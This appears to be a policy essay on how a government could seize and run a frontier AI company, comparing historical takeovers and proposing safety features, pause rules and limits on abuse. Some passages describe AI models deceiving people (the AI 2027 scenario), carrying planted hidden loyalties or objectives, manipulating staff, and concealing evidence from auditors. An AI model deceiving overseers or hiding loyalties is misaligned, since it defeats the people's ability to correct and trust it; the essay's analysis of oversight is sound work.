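Troops kept pickets a mile away, according to a newspaper caption in the photograph archive Calisphere (1941). *Army Takes Over Plant*, a wire report in Papers Past, quotes a telegram to Washington in which the Army's area commander said employees were "streaming in". *The Army and Industrial Manpower* (Fairchild and Grossman, 1959), an official Army history, reports that production resumed within three days and that the Army returned the plant after three weeks. The Army had no finished plan when it took over the plant. The War Department had been studying how to seize a factory, but its staff wrote up the results only in mid-June, after the seizure.

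The Army could move so fast because the company's managers knew how to build aircraft and wanted to continue. Officers had to get the strikers back to work, but they did not have to make engineering decisions. In November 1943 the Army took over a group of strike-bound leather tanneries in and around Salem, Massachusetts, where the managers also cooperated. The tanneries reopened two days later with 82 percent of their workers.

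Seizures aimed at managers went less smoothly. Air Associates, a small supplier of aircraft parts, had rejected government rulings in a dispute with its union. On 30 October 1941 the War Department recommended a seizure, the president signed the order within hours, and a colonel took possession the next morning. The workers were back within three days, but the company was short of money and its managers would not negotiate. The War Department advanced money on its contracts and pressed the directors to replace the management. The company reached an agreement with the union on 26 December, and the Army left three days later, after almost nine weeks. Within three months production had fallen behind again, and it improved only when the old managers regained control in April 1942. This is only one case at a small company, but officials who dismiss uncooperative managers may lose people they need.

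At S. A. Woods, a Boston company that made artillery shells and woodworking machines, the managers refused to help. President Roosevelt ordered the seizure on 19 August 1942, while the shell plant was in full production. In late September the Army decided to have another private firm run the plants, the Murray Company of Texas, which made machinery for processing cotton. Murray ran them until the end of August 1945, but the War Department never used this method again. A company from a related trade could learn to make shells, but only a few companies could take over a frontier AI laboratory's work, and all of them are rivals that would like to see its methods.

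The seizure of Montgomery Ward, a mail-order and retail company, was harder still. The Commerce Department took over some of its properties in the spring of 1944, handled the job poorly, and gave them back after about two weeks. When the dispute with the unions resumed, the government sent in the Army on 28 December. By then the Army had considerable practice and a manual, published in August 1943, for officers conducting seizures. The managers still refused to cooperate. Officers impounded the company's records and dismissed store managers and senior supervisors. They also had to take over several establishments outside the dispute, because the seized properties could not operate without them.

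The company's court case then slowed the Army down but did not remove it. A federal judge ruled the seizure illegal but left the Army in place during the appeal. Officers feared weakening the government's case, so they did little to enforce the labour orders that had prompted the seizure. An appeals court reversed the ruling in June 1945. Most of the unions' demands were in effect by October, when the Army withdrew after nearly ten months. An AI company's lawyers could similarly make officials afraid to change anything, even if the lawyers failed to remove them.

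Between November 1943 and July 1945 the War Department carried out 25 seizures, about half of the government's total. It had objected to being assigned ten of them. These cases show that an experienced organization can seize ordinary businesses repeatedly, but in most of them the government wanted to end a labour dispute and had no views on how the work should be done. President Truman's 1952 steel seizure followed the same pattern, and the companies' own presidents managed the mills.

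### Why a weekend was enough in 2008

Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac are much closer to a frontier AI company in size. In 2008 they held or guaranteed more than $5 trillion of mortgages and related assets. On Saturday 6 September the Federal Housing Finance Agency (FHFA) put both into conservatorship and appointed new chief executives, and both companies were open for business on Monday.

The agency could do this in a weekend because most of the preparation was complete. Congress had passed the necessary law 38 days earlier, on 30 July, according to the agency's inspector general (FHFA-OIG, 2012). The law set out the grounds for a conservatorship and gave the conservator power to run the whole business. It also generally barred courts from restraining the conservator (FHFA-OIG, *FHFA's Conservatorships of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac*, 2015). It protected directors who agreed to the conservatorship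 in good faith from shareholder lawsuits, which made agreeing easier. Both boards consented (FHFA, *History of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac Conservatorships*).

The companies also already had a supervisor, FHFA, which had just replaced an office that had been able to examine them since 1992. Its staff therefore knew how the businesses worked, whom to call and where to find the accounts. At the same time, the Treasury began buying preferred stock in the companies to support them, which gave lenders a reason to keep dealing with them.

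The last advantage was that most of the staff stayed. Keeping them was one of the agency's main concerns in the early months, along with a smooth change of chief executives. The new leaders had a working organization below them, and millions of mortgages continued under familiar rules.

FHFA's weekend takeover of the companies did not extend to their daily decisions. Two months later, in November 2008, it delegated most of its authority back to them, according to CU Times' *Audit recommends FHFA tighten the regulator reins* (2012). A later audit found that FHFA had not required approval for some major decisions, including Fannie Mae's lending standards for family homes and a programme that transferred the servicing of more than 700,000 loans.

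In 2012 FHFA's inspector general found that the agency did not independently test the companies' decisions and might have too few examiners. FHFA's director told Congress in January 2015 that the agency was involved in "virtually every decision". Its staff attended board meetings and weekly management committees. The inspector general pointed out that several of its own reports had questioned that oversight. More than six years after the takeover, the agency and its inspector general still disagreed about how closely the agency was directing the companies.

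Delegating decisions did limited damage at a mortgage company because last month's lending rules usually still worked this month. At the hypothetical AI company, officials would be delegating the same decisions that would have made them consider a takeover, such as which experiment to run next and whether to trust the new model.

Ten days after the mortgage companies' takeover, on 16 September, the Federal Reserve agreed to rescue the insurer AIG with an $85 billion loan, but without the same preparation. Edward Liddy, a former head of the insurer Allstate, became chief executive within two days. The Federal Reserve had never supervised AIG. A savings-bank regulator oversaw the parent company, and state officials oversaw most of its American insurance businesses. The government rewrote the rescue in November and again in March, by which time its commitments had reached about $182 billion.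 A standing supervisor lets officials learn about a company before they take charge, but it doesn't guarantee good figures. Losses at Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac also exceeded early expectations.

Britain had no suitable law for taking over a bank when depositors queued to withdraw their money from Northern Rock, a mortgage bank, in September 2007. The government lent to the bank, guaranteed its deposits and spent months looking for a private buyer. On Sunday 17 February 2008 it announced that it would nationalize the bank and that Ron Sandler, a former chief executive of Lloyd's of London, would run it. Parliament passed a law by 21 February, and the government took ownership the next day.

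That law also covered other failing banks. In September 2008 the Treasury used it to nationalize Bradford & Bingley, another mortgage lender, over a weekend, whereas the first nationalization had taken five months. Ministers moved faster partly because the wider financial panic made them readier to act, and partly because they no longer had to write and pass a law.

### British Steel

Parliament acted even faster for British Steel. The company's Chinese owner, Jingye, planned to close the two blast furnaces at Scunthorpe, in northern England. Blast furnaces are difficult and expensive to restart once they cool, so the government had days to intervene. Ministers recalled Parliament on Saturday 12 April 2025, and it passed the Steel Industry (Special Measures) Act the same day. The Act let ministers direct how the company used its assets, according to AJ Bell's *British Steel could be nationalised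 within days; royal assent granted* (2026).

Officials went to the site that weekend and helped secure coal and iron ore. The workforce kept making steel, and executives from inside the company became its interim leaders within days. Control therefore followed the order almost immediately, and output did not have to recover from a shutdown. The officials were in a strong position because the workers wanted the furnaces to stay open and knew how to run them.

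On 26 March 2026, nearly a year after Parliament's emergency session, officials were still on site at British Steel, supporting operations and monitoring public spending, according to UK Parliament's *British Steel* (2026). The government was spending about £1.3 million a day on operations, according to a National Audit Office figure cited in The Chemical Engineer's *British Steel is now owned by the public* (2026). At that rate, it would have spent roughly £600 million in the 15 months before nationalization.

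The UK government announced legislation to let it nationalize British Steel on 11 May 2026, in *New legislation gives government power to bring British Steel into public ownership* (2026). The legislation became law on 15 July, and the government took ownership the next day, according to Railway Pro's *British Steel enters public ownership to safeguard UK steel industry* (2026). Manx Radio's *British Steel taken into public ownership* reports that the government also appointed a new leadership team. The government had still not settled whether Jingye would be paid anything, and Fortune (2026) reports that this will depend on an independent evaluation.

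The British Steel case is good evidence that a state can take control of a company first and settle ownership much later. But officials entered the Scunthorpe steelworks to keep a familiar process running, whereas keeping everything running at the hypothetical AI company would mean letting the intelligence explosion continue.

### Nexperia and the part out of reach

The Dutch intervention at Nexperia had a purpose closer to that of an AI takeover. Nexperia, a Nijmegen company owned by China's Wingtech, makes simple chips that carmakers use in large numbers. The Dutch government feared that critical knowledge and production capacity would leave Europe, according to IO+'s *Dutch court orders investigation over Nexperia's conduct* (2026). On 30 September 2025 the government used a Cold War-era law to give Economic Affairs Minister Vincent Karremans the final say over company decisions, according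 to Jacobs's *Dutch government hands chipmaker Nexperia back to Chinese owner after political standoff*.

The Enterprise Chamber, a specialized court in Amsterdam, reinforced this control in early October. It suspended Zhang Xuezheng, Nexperia's chief executive and the founder of Wingtech, and put an independent administrator in charge of the shares' voting rights. Existing managers then ran the company under an interim chief executive, Stefan Tilger, alongside a court-appointed director, according to Evertiq's *Dutch court orders investigation into Nexperia governance* (2026). The Dutch authorities controlled the head office within about a week.

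The Dutch government and court did not control Nexperia's Chinese factory. About 70 percent of the company's shipments had come from this plant in Dongguan, according to Yicai Global's *Chipmaker Nexperia Has Rebuilt Supply Chain in China Despite Control Dispute* (2026). China blocked exports from the plant in October. Honda and other carmakers had to halt production of some models, according to The Independent's *Dutch court orders investigation into semiconductor chipmaker Nexperia*. China lifted the ban after President Trump met President Xi, and the Dutch government gave up its own powers in November as a gesture of goodwill. The court's measures stayed in force, so the owner did not regain control.

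By then the company was splitting in two. The Chinese unit complained that the head office had stopped sending it wafers, the silicon discs from which it cuts chips. The head office said the unit was ignoring its instructions. Yicai Global reported that the Chinese unit had largely rebuilt its own supply chain by September 2026. Evertiq's *Nexperia officials to sound out investors* (2026) reports that in November the court-appointed officials said Wingtech controlled the Chinese subsidiaries and had in effect separated them from the rest of the group. Nexperia was still adding capacity in Malaysia and the Philippines to replace what it had lost.

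Chinese and Dutch courts also issued conflicting orders. In August a court in Dongguan froze 2.14 billion yuan of Nexperia's assets. On 11 November the Enterprise Chamber ordered Wingtech, under threat of fines, to withdraw some of its claims in China and stop obstructing Nexperia. Wingtech says the fines could total €300 million and that the order has no legal effect in China. More than 13 months after the intervention, the old supply chain had still not been restored.

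American AI companies are less exposed in that they do not depend on a factory in China, but they rent computers abroad, have foreign staff and depend on chips from Taiwan. The Dongguan managers needed almost a year to replace the supplies they had received from Europe. Managers of a foreign data centre with a copy of the weights would need only their own chips to keep running the model. An American takeover could leave a second group with the same model, beyond the reach of an American court.

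### When there is nothing to take over

Sometimes the state has had to build most of an organization itself. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, Congress decided that federal employees should screen airline passengers, a job that airlines had contracted out to private security firms. The law, which President George W. Bush signed on 19 November, created the Transportation Security Administration and gave it one year to put its own screeners in more than 400 airports.

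In February 2002 the new agency took over the airlines' contracts, so the same guards kept doing the same job for a different employer. It then hired more than 50,000 people and met the deadline. Because of the rush, the cost of one recruitment contract grew from about $100 million to more than $700 million, and the agency later dismissed over 1,000 screeners after completing their background checks. This took a year even with strong public support and plenty of money, although a new screener needed only 40 hours in a classroom and 60 hours of training on the job, far less training than an AI researcher needs.

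The Manhattan Project is the only one of these cases in which the state ran research at the limits of knowledge. General Leslie Groves took command on 17 September 1942. Within days he had secured a large stock of uranium ore, approved the purchase of a site in Tennessee and obtained the highest priority for scarce materials. The project tested its first bomb 34 months after his appointment, on 16 July 1945. Groves hired companies such as DuPont to build and run plants, rather than seizing the companies, and left most scientific decisions to the physicist Robert Oppenheimer and his colleagues at Los Alamos.

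The Manhattan Project could change direction quickly once it was set up. In the summer of 1944, measurements showed that plutonium from its reactors would not work in the gun-type bomb the laboratory had planned. Oppenheimer reorganized Los Alamos around a different design within weeks, and that design worked when it was tested the following July. This is good evidence that research under state command can adapt to surprises. But Oppenheimer was a scientist who had led the laboratory from the beginning, and the state had spent well over a year assembling the people around him.

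### The cases compared

Times in the table run from the legal order unless otherwise noted. The entries for competent direction are partly judgements, because nobody records when officials come to understand a business.

| Case | Legal order | Control | Competent direction | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US railways, 1917 | Proclamation under an existing law | 2 days | Up to 5 months | Congestion eased in spring 1918 |
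| North American Aviation, 1941 | Same-day order during the strike | Same day | Left to existing managers | Resumed within 3 days |
| Air Associates, 1941 | Hours after the Army's request | Next morning | New management within 9 weeks | Resumed within 3 days, then slipped |
| S. A. Woods, 1942 | 1 day after referral to the president | Managers refused to help | Outside company chosen after about 5 weeks | Shell plant was already running |
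| Montgomery Ward, 1944 | 7 days after referral to the president | Officers dismissed managers who resisted | Limited for most of 10 months | Most of the business was not on strike |
| Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, 2008 | 38 days after the law | A weekend | Mostly delegated back after 2 months | Continued |
| AIG, 2008 | Loan agreed in 1 day | New chief executive within 2 days | Existing staff; rescue rewritten twice in 6 months | Insurance business continued |
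| Northern Rock, 2008 | 5 months after the bank run | 1 day after the law | Named manager with existing staff | State chose to shrink the bank |
| British Steel, 2025 | Law passed in 1 day | Same weekend | Existing staff with officials on site | Continued |
| Nexperia, 2025 | 1 day | Head office in about a week; Chinese plant lost | Existing managers with court appointees | Old supply chain still broken after 13 months |
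| Airport screening, 2001 | 10 weeks after the attacks | 3 months | About a year | Screening continued with the old guards |
| Manhattan Project, 1942 | Existing project placed under Groves | Within days | Built up over more than a year | First test after 34 months |

A government can reasonably hope to get a legal order and basic obedience within a few days if it has a usable law and the people at the company either agree with it or see no point in resisting. The June 2026 order that took Fable 5 offline fits this pattern, because Anthropic carried it out itself within hours.

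The state directed the work itself, to some degree, on the railways, in airport screening and in the Manhattan Project. It tried to do so at Montgomery Ward, and at S. A. Woods it hired someone else to direct the work. None of these efforts produced competent direction within a month. The three-day recovery at North American Aviation is very weak evidence of how fast officials could learn to run a laboratory, because nobody asked them to run the factory's engineering.

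None of the seized companies used a technology that changed from month to month. Aircraft improved quickly during the war, but an officer who arrived at Inglewood in June would still have recognized the production line in July. Mortgages, steel and Nexperia's basic chips change more slowly than aircraft did. The Manhattan Project involved rapid discovery, but it was a new organization built around its scientists, so officials never had to understand an unfamiliar laboratory within days.

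At a multiplier of 6, the hypothetical company would make 18 days of ordinary progress in the three days it took to restart Inglewood. It would make about seven months of progress in the roughly five weeks the Army took to choose a new operator for S. A. Woods, and two and a half years of progress in the five months McAdoo took to put his own managers in charge of the railways. Officials who were still learning would fall further behind unless they first stopped or slowed the research. A halt would keep the company from changing, but they would still have to learn how to run it.

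In some ways, the historical record also makes a fast takeover look easier than it would be at an AI company. Governments mostly seized companies that were on strike, failing or dependent on public money. A thriving AI company could afford better lawyers than Air Associates, and its researchers could find other jobs more easily than the staff of a failing bank. On the other hand, government officials could take control of all an AI company's sites at once through its software, which McAdoo could not do with the railways.

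### What would have to be ready

The 2008 takeovers suggest that a government can save the most time by preparing before an emergency. The most obvious preparation is a standby conservatorship law. Besides setting out the conservator's powers, the law should protect directors who consent to a takeover, as the law for Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac did. It should also provide money from the first day, because a seized laboratory would still have to pay its staff and cloud providers. If officials had to ask Congress for the first payment, suppliers could start looking for other customers.

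The government should also name the manager in advance. Britain had Sandler ready when it announced the nationalization of Northern Rock, whereas the Commerce Department was unprepared to run Montgomery Ward and failed. An AI company would need someone who has run large technical teams, and perhaps 20 or 30 engineers who have recently worked on frontier models. They would need to have security clearances already, and would have to sell any shares in the company and its rivals. Their knowledge would go out of date quickly. If a laboratory had been doing research at six times the ordinary pace, an engineer who left it a year ago would have missed six years' worth of ordinary research.

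For that reason, some of the team should come from inspectors already inside the company. They would know which administrators control the weights, how fast research normally goes and which managers the staff trust. The examiners of Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac had 16 years to learn this. AI inspectors could probably learn the essentials in a few months, but they would need access to unreleased models and a legal right to report what they see. The outside evaluators that Anthropic and OpenAI have agreed to admit could provide some of this knowledge, but they don't work for the government, and companies may limit what the evaluators disclose.

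The named manager's team needs to rehearse gaining access as well as plan it. Twice a year, the team could practise the first night's steps with the company's administrators and cloud providers, from finding every copy of the weights to securing the logs. They would also stop and restart a real training run, and phone the officials they would need in each foreign country where the company has computers.

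Someone should time each step of the exercise and repeat the ones that fail. When OpenAI's automatic stop failed in September 2026, its staff took hours to stop the training run by hand. A government team trying this for the first time during a seizure would almost certainly do worse. To avoid handing over passwords in advance, the company could create emergency accounts that open only when a company officer and a government official both use their keys. These accounts would attract thieves, so the exercise should also test whether an unauthorized login raises an alarm. The company officer could also refuse to help during the seizure, so the law would need to let someone else replace that key.

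Companies would have good reasons to object to these preparations. Drills would interrupt research and show officials where the most valuable secrets are. Managers might tell inspectors less if they thought every answer made a seizure easier. Critics of state control could add that a president with a trained team and a law already in place may use them too readily. Congress could reduce that danger by requiring an independent finding before the team goes in, and by letting officials use the same preparations for a short halt. A company that expected an inspection and a three-day stop might cooperate more than one that expected a seizure.

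At the hypothetical company, the government could have begun preparing in June, when the multiplier reached 3. Three months would be enough to choose a manager, place a few inspectors and hold one or two drills, though perhaps not to pass a law. If the government had done none of this by that Monday in September, it would have to rely on the existing managers, as the Army did at Inglewood. That could work for a short halt if the chief executive, who raised the alarm, agreed to it. If the managers refused, officials would have to learn how the laboratory worked while the people who understood it best resisted them.

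## Running the project and giving it back

After a takeover, someone would have to decide what the company's researchers and models do next. In RAND's Day After AGI exercises, players act as cabinet-level security officials and recommend a response to an AI crisis. *Infinite Potential*, by Predd, Chessen and Smith, reports that in one exercise the players' advice depended on how much time they thought they had. Those who expected whoever got AGI first to gain a lasting advantage wanted a more aggressive response, which would have meant bypassing normal government procedures. Real officials who felt the same urgency might put whichever agency was ready in charge, without asking how it would use the company or when it would give up control.

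### Who would be in command

The White House would probably turn first to Jay Clayton's Super Intelligence Force. It could coordinate the agencies, but its members have other jobs and it has no laboratory. An existing agency would have to supply most of the staff unless Congress created a new one.

The Defense Department has the most money and long experience with large technical contracts. But it mostly buys AI systems rather than building them, and its dispute with Anthropic gave researchers a reason to distrust it. The Energy Department's laboratories design nuclear weapons, run some of the world's fastest supercomputers and already employ scientists through contractors, but they have never trained a leading AI model. The National Security Agency (NSA) knows the most about how foreign spies steal data, but a contractor, Edward Snowden, took a vast number of its documents in 2013.

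A new civilian body would be the easiest to hold accountable but the slowest to set up. The Atomic Energy Act became law in August 1946, a year after Hiroshima, and the civilian Atomic Energy Commission took over the bomb project from the Army the following January. The commission both promoted and regulated nuclear power until Congress separated the two jobs in 1974. A new AI body should not both promote and regulate AI.

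| Commander | Competence | Secrecy | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defense Department | Strong at contracts, weaker at frontier research | High | Inspector general and several committees, but the secretary can limit reports on the most secret programmes to a few members |
| Energy Department laboratories | Strong at science and computing, new to frontier AI | High | Inspector general, committees and an outside safety board for nuclear sites |
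| NSA | Strong at security, no public record of training frontier models | Highest | Mainly two intelligence committees that meet in private |
| New body with a board | Depends on whom it can hire | Has to build its own system | Potentially the best, if Congress gives the board real powers |

*The US Government's Role in Advanced AI Development*, by Anderson-Samways and Delaney, reports a 46 percent chance that the military or an intelligence agency would control a government-led project, rather than a civilian agency such as the Energy Department. The estimate comes from a three-hour workshop with six professional forecasters and five experts on American AI policy.

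For the first weeks, a mixed team would work better than any single agency. The company's managers could keep running the laboratory under a named civilian manager, while NSA staff protect the weights and Energy Department scientists help test the model. The partnership would still be awkward. In *DoD & AGI Preparedness*, Beall (2025) says he thinks the cultural divide between Silicon Valley and Washington is more dangerous than any foreign adversary. He wants technologists to join the government and would accept nationalization only as a drastic measure.

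### Seven safety features

*Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (Hastings-Woodhouse, 2025) proposes seven features for a project under direct government control, without taking a position on whether there should be one. Hastings-Woodhouse drew on semi-structured interviews with experts in AI safety and governance, but she doesn't say how many people she interviewed or how she combined their answers. Readers can therefore judge the proposals only by their reasoning and by precedents from other dangerous industries.

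The first feature is a reporting system. Technical teams would report to the leadership at regular intervals, perhaps quarterly, and also whenever they increased computing by a set factor or a model showed an ability from an agreed list. At a multiplier of 6, each quarter would contain 18 months of ordinary research, so the other two triggers would matter more. Urgent warnings would travel through a channel like CRITIC, which American agencies have used since 1959 to alert the president. In its first year, CRITIC cut the time critical intelligence took to reach the White House from nine and a half hours to less than an hour. Staff who disagreed with a safety decision could take it to a panel outside their chain of command, anonymously if they wished.

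Under the pause rules, any member of the technical staff could halt a training run, much as any worker on a Toyota assembly line can stop production. One designated colleague would carry out the halt and would have no contact with the model, so that it couldn't manipulate them. OpenAI's confusion in September over whether to stop a run is a good argument for naming that person. A saboteur could misuse the power, but only briefly, because longer halts would need more senior approval.

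Restarting would be harder than stopping. The teams would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is acceptably safe. They would do this before each main stage of training, before using a model internally and before giving it new permissions. A supermajority of the board would have to agree.

The third feature is that board, which would be made up of technical experts under civilian leadership. It could forbid a training run or an internal use of a model but would have no say over strategy. Hastings-Woodhouse proposes appointing its members much as the government appoints those of the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president nominates the nuclear board's five members, the Senate confirms them, and no more than three may belong to one party. The nuclear board can only make recommendations, but she wants the AI board to have binding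 authority, which requires an Act of Congress.

The next two teams would separately audit the project and monitor its risks. The auditors, perhaps working under a special inspector general like the one Congress created for the reconstruction of Afghanistan, would try to show how the project's safety methods could fail. The risk team's only job would be to estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage. Hastings-Woodhouse separates this team from the managers because wanting to proceed might bias their estimates. She concedes that there is no well-established method for making such estimates.

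A fifth group would monitor foreign AI programmes and plan for crises, including stolen weights, a threat of war and an attempted coup inside the project. It would be independent of the developers, who might exaggerate China's progress to justify working faster. Some Manhattan Project scientists later concluded that inaccurate assessments of German and Soviet progress had made them less careful.

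The sixth feature is a separate project, possibly at the Energy Department's Sandia National Laboratories, to develop ways of verifying an international limit on AI. Its staff wouldn't need access to the secret model, so foreign scientists could take part. In 1988 the United States and the Soviet Union jointly tested methods for monitoring nuclear explosions, although they were still rivals.

The last is a plan for automated research that limits AI systems' authority and how much they may speed up the work. Hastings-Woodhouse reasons that research going 30 times as fast may need at least 30 times as many hours of human review. If 50 people could once check the hypothetical company's research, the company would now need 300, probably after some had resigned. Capping the speedup at 2 times would reduce that to 100. Reviewers could use AI to save time, but then someone would have to check that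 AI as well.

Hastings-Woodhouse did not write for a project that starts overnight, so the timings in this table are estimates.

| Feature | Possible within weeks | What takes longer |
|---|---|---|
| Reporting | List of abilities, emergency channel, dissent panel | Stronger legal protection for whistleblowers |
| Pause rules | Right to halt, named contact, first drill | Reliable tests for the most dangerous abilities |
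| Board | Interim panel whose vetoes the manager promises to respect | Binding powers, by Act of Congress |
| Audit and risk | Small teams from outside evaluators | A special inspector general |
| Intelligence and planning | Analysts on loan, outline plans | Detailed plans that officials have rehearsed |
| Verification | A research team | Devices that monitor chips, with prototypes after about 18 months |
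| Automated research | Cap on the agents' chips and permissions | A full programme of automated safety research |

The cap on automated research would help most in an emergency, since the manager could impose it in a day. The interim panel is the weakest substitute in the table, because a manager who promises to respect its veto can break that promise when it matters.

### Pausing, continuing or redirecting the research

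After the initial halt, the manager has to decide what the research is now for. A longer pause makes sense if the government took over to find out whether the model was safe, or to reassure China. That pause needs a list of tests and an end date, or it will drag on. If the government acted mainly to stay ahead of China, a long pause would defeat the purpose, because the company would have kept a larger lead without the takeover.

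Continuing at full speed may protect the lead, but if the government took over because nobody understood the new model, the same dangerous research would continue under people who understood it even less.

The manager could instead keep the staff and chips busy with different work, such as testing the model, repairing security and studying how to control its successors. AI 2027, a scenario by the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo and four co-authors, describes such a change. A joint committee of executives and officials votes 6–4 to slow down the leading company, OpenBrain, after signs that its best model is deceiving people. Several dozen outside specialists join the company. They question isolated copies of the model, catch them in contradictory lies and have it shut down. Its replacement, whose reasoning people can read, makes research 20 times faster, down from 70 times with the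 old model.

In the fictional scenario, OpenBrain loses its two-month lead over its Chinese rival. Its authors say that neither of the two endings is a recommendation, but the scenario shows that a government should expect to give up some of its lead to get a safer model. AI Futures Project's *Early US policy priorities for AGI* calls one such strategy "burn the lead", meaning that the leader uses up its advantage to make AI safer. The paper's Plan A is an international agreement to slow down, with checks that neither side is cheating.

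Hastings-Woodhouse doubts that anyone can yet write a complete safety case for models much more advanced than today's, and concludes that pauses will probably be necessary. The most defensible plan for the hypothetical company is therefore a short pause, then safety work, and new training only after the board approves a safety case for it. Redirecting the model towards weapons or domestic surveillance would confirm the worst suspicions about why the government took over. The takeover order should state its purpose precisely enough for a judge or a member of Congress to notice such a change.

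### Abuse by the people in charge

One danger of concentrating power is that an official who alone decides who trains the model could have someone give it a secret loyalty. The model might then pass that loyalty on to every successor it helps train.

Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* recommends dividing the work so that no team controls every stage. One team would write the rules for the model's behaviour, another would turn them into training data, and a third would train the model. At least two people would review all the code. Engineers would record a digital fingerprint of the finished weights and store it in several places, so others could detect any later change.

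Auditors would still have to look for loyalties that someone added to the model before the fingerprint. Forethought cites an experiment in which researchers trained a model to have a hidden objective and asked teams to find it. A team that could only question the model failed, while teams with access to its training data succeeded. Inspectors who may question the model but not see how the project trained it would therefore provide false reassurance.

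Secrecy from Congress is a more familiar abuse. In June 1943 Senator Harry Truman, who ran an inquiry into wartime spending, asked about a plant in Washington State that made plutonium for the atomic bomb. Secretary of War Henry Stimson told him it was part of a secret project, and Truman dropped the matter. Stimson had a good reason for secrecy, but an official hiding an abuse could give the same reason. Forethought wants legislative committees and courts, and ideally allied governments, to oversee any central project. Members of both parties would need their own security-cleared technical advisers to help them recognize what a briefing leaves out.

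The model could also help officials find compromising material on opponents, plan prosecutions or write propaganda. In AI 2027, a joint Oversight Committee tries to prevent plotting by letting all its members read the logs of everyone's conversations with the models. This would help members watch one another but would not protect people outside the committee. The committee has five to ten technology executives and five to ten government officials, including the president, but no judge and no seat reserved for the opposition party. Inspectors outside the executive branch should therefore be able to read the logs directly. They would need AI to search so much text, preferably another company's model, because a disloyal model might conceal evidence against itself.

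The takeover order should ban domestic surveillance, work for a political party or campaign, and any unapproved change to a model's loyalties. Using a version without safeguards should require two people's permission each time. A president could rewrite the order, so it should also require him to notify Congress before any change takes effect. He might ignore that requirement too, but he would have to break a published rule to do so. Forethought expects such measures to work best against opportunists, who might abuse power if it were easy but wouldn't dismantle several protections to do it.

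| Safeguard | Signs that it has failed |
|---|---|
| Split authority | One person requests and approves a change, or emergency exceptions become routine |
| Fingerprints of the weights | The weights no longer match, and no approved training explains it |
| Audits for secret loyalties | The model behaves differently for one official, or auditors lose access to the training data |
| Logs open to inspectors | Gaps in the record, exempt accounts, or busy chips with no matching entries |
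| Limits in the order | Secret amendments, or requests about opposition politicians, journalists or judges |
| Reports to Congress | Members learn of major decisions from the press, or only the president's allies get briefings |

None of these signs proves a plot; a gap in the logs, for example, may come from a broken disk. But the board should treat an unexplained gap as a reason to stop training until someone finds the cause.

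### The other companies

Taking over one company would gain little time if its rivals were close behind. Cotra put the leading companies within a few months of one another. *AI 2027* puts OpenBrain three to nine months ahead of the other American companies. In a later scenario, AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026), two competitors enter 2027 only one month behind, because several companies seemed to be competing for the lead when the group wrote it.

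China is probably further behind. Epoch AI estimated at the start of 2026 that Chinese models had trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months since 2023, with a range of four to fourteen. That estimate relies on released models, so it can miss unreleased progress on either side. A theft of weights could also close the gap immediately.

A rival on the same path but three months behind the hypothetical company would have a multiplier of 3 now and reach 6 in December. Stopping only the seized company would therefore delay an intelligence explosion by about three months, or by one month if the rival were only one month behind.

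The government could seize all the leading companies. At November prices, Anthropic and OpenAI alone would cost about $3 trillion. Officials would need a capable team for each company on the same night, and no rival laboratory would be left to audit the project's models.

In AI 2027, the president instead uses the Defense Production Act to shut down the advanced AI projects of the five trailing American companies and sell most of their compute to OpenBrain. This raises OpenBrain's share of the world's AI computing power from 20 to 50 percent, compared with 10 percent for China's main project. The companies cooperate in return for concessions, including a place in the combined project, so the scenario doesn't test whether a president could force this on companies that refused.

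A real merger would take longer than the story suggests. The companies use several kinds of chip, so engineers would have to adapt the software before one model could use them all. In the story, OpenBrain ends up with two and a half times as much computing power, which would help in a race but could defeat the purpose of a takeover meant to slow the research.

A temporary stop to frontier development at every leading company fits a safety emergency better than control of one company alone. The government would limit the same activities at each company, such as training above a certain size and using the newest models to develop their successors, but companies could keep serving customers. Inspectors would check the companies' chips to verify compliance. The limit would have to cover the seized company too, or the government would gain a monopoly by halting its competitors. Without a new law,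 the stop would depend largely on the companies' consent.

A halt of two or three months would be shorter than the smallest gap with China in Epoch AI's estimate, but that comparison would not hold if China had the weights. Merging the remaining private projects could wait, since in Belfield's proposed allied partnership the members absorb them only in the fourth of five phases.

### Ending the takeover

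Hastings-Woodhouse wants the project to plan its "end-state" from the beginning, but she means what the country would do with AGI. She proposes no terms for returning a company. Those terms belong in the order or law that starts the takeover, because officials will have less reason to agree to them once the model is useful.

In the War Labor Disputes Act of 1943, Congress required the government to return a seized plant within 60 days after the plant regained its earlier efficiency. An AI company would need a different test, since its research may never have slowed down. The law could end the government's possession when the board finds that the company meets specified standards for security, testing and outside inspection. It should also set a fixed end date, perhaps 90 days after the takeover, in case the board never makes that finding.

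Renewal should require a vote in both chambers of Congress, because an emergency that a president can renew alone may never end. Jimmy Carter declared one over Iran in November 1979, and presidents have extended it every year for more than four decades. Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac were still in conservatorship at the end of 2025, seventeen years after the government took control. From 2013 the Treasury took nearly all their profits for several years, so they could not build up the capital they needed to leave. An agency that kept an AI company's profits, or came to depend on its model, would have a similar reason to keep control.

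To make a return possible, an independent custodian should record on the first day what the government has taken. The record should include fingerprints of the weights, the code, the contracts and the list of people with access. Officials should keep their own work in separate systems. When government control ends, the owners would get back the passwords, records, customer contracts and original weights, along with any new models the law or a settlement gave them. Outside inspectors would then search government computers for copies.

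When the company's managers return, classification could keep them from learning how its new model works. The law should require the government to decide before the exit date what it will declassify, and to pay for what it keeps secret. Tests might also show that the new model is too dangerous to give back. The government could then return the business and the older models, and pay compensation for keeping or destroying the new one.

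When officials return the company, they can't bring back researchers who have joined a rival, customers who have switched to other suppliers, or a lead it has lost to competitors. Government engineers would still know the company's methods, although the law could bar them from working for its competitors for a year or two. After a year of rapid research, most of the technology would be unfamiliar to the returning managers.

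The company might also leave government possession without returning to its old owners. It could become a contractor-run laboratory or join an allied programme. Forethought's *An international project to develop AGI* tentatively prefers a coalition of democracies, including the United States, to the other feasible ways of developing superintelligence, though it warns of bureaucracy and concentrated power. Either choice would turn an emergency measure into a lasting policy, so Congress should vote on it separately and settle what the owners are due.

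Officials who did not intend to give up control of the company would probably announce a series of short extensions. Other signs would be new tests added after the company had passed the old ones, long leases in the government's name, and agencies that had stopped keeping a substitute for the model. Congress could make staying harder by ending the project's funding on the same day as its legal authority, so officials would have to ask Congress to renew both.
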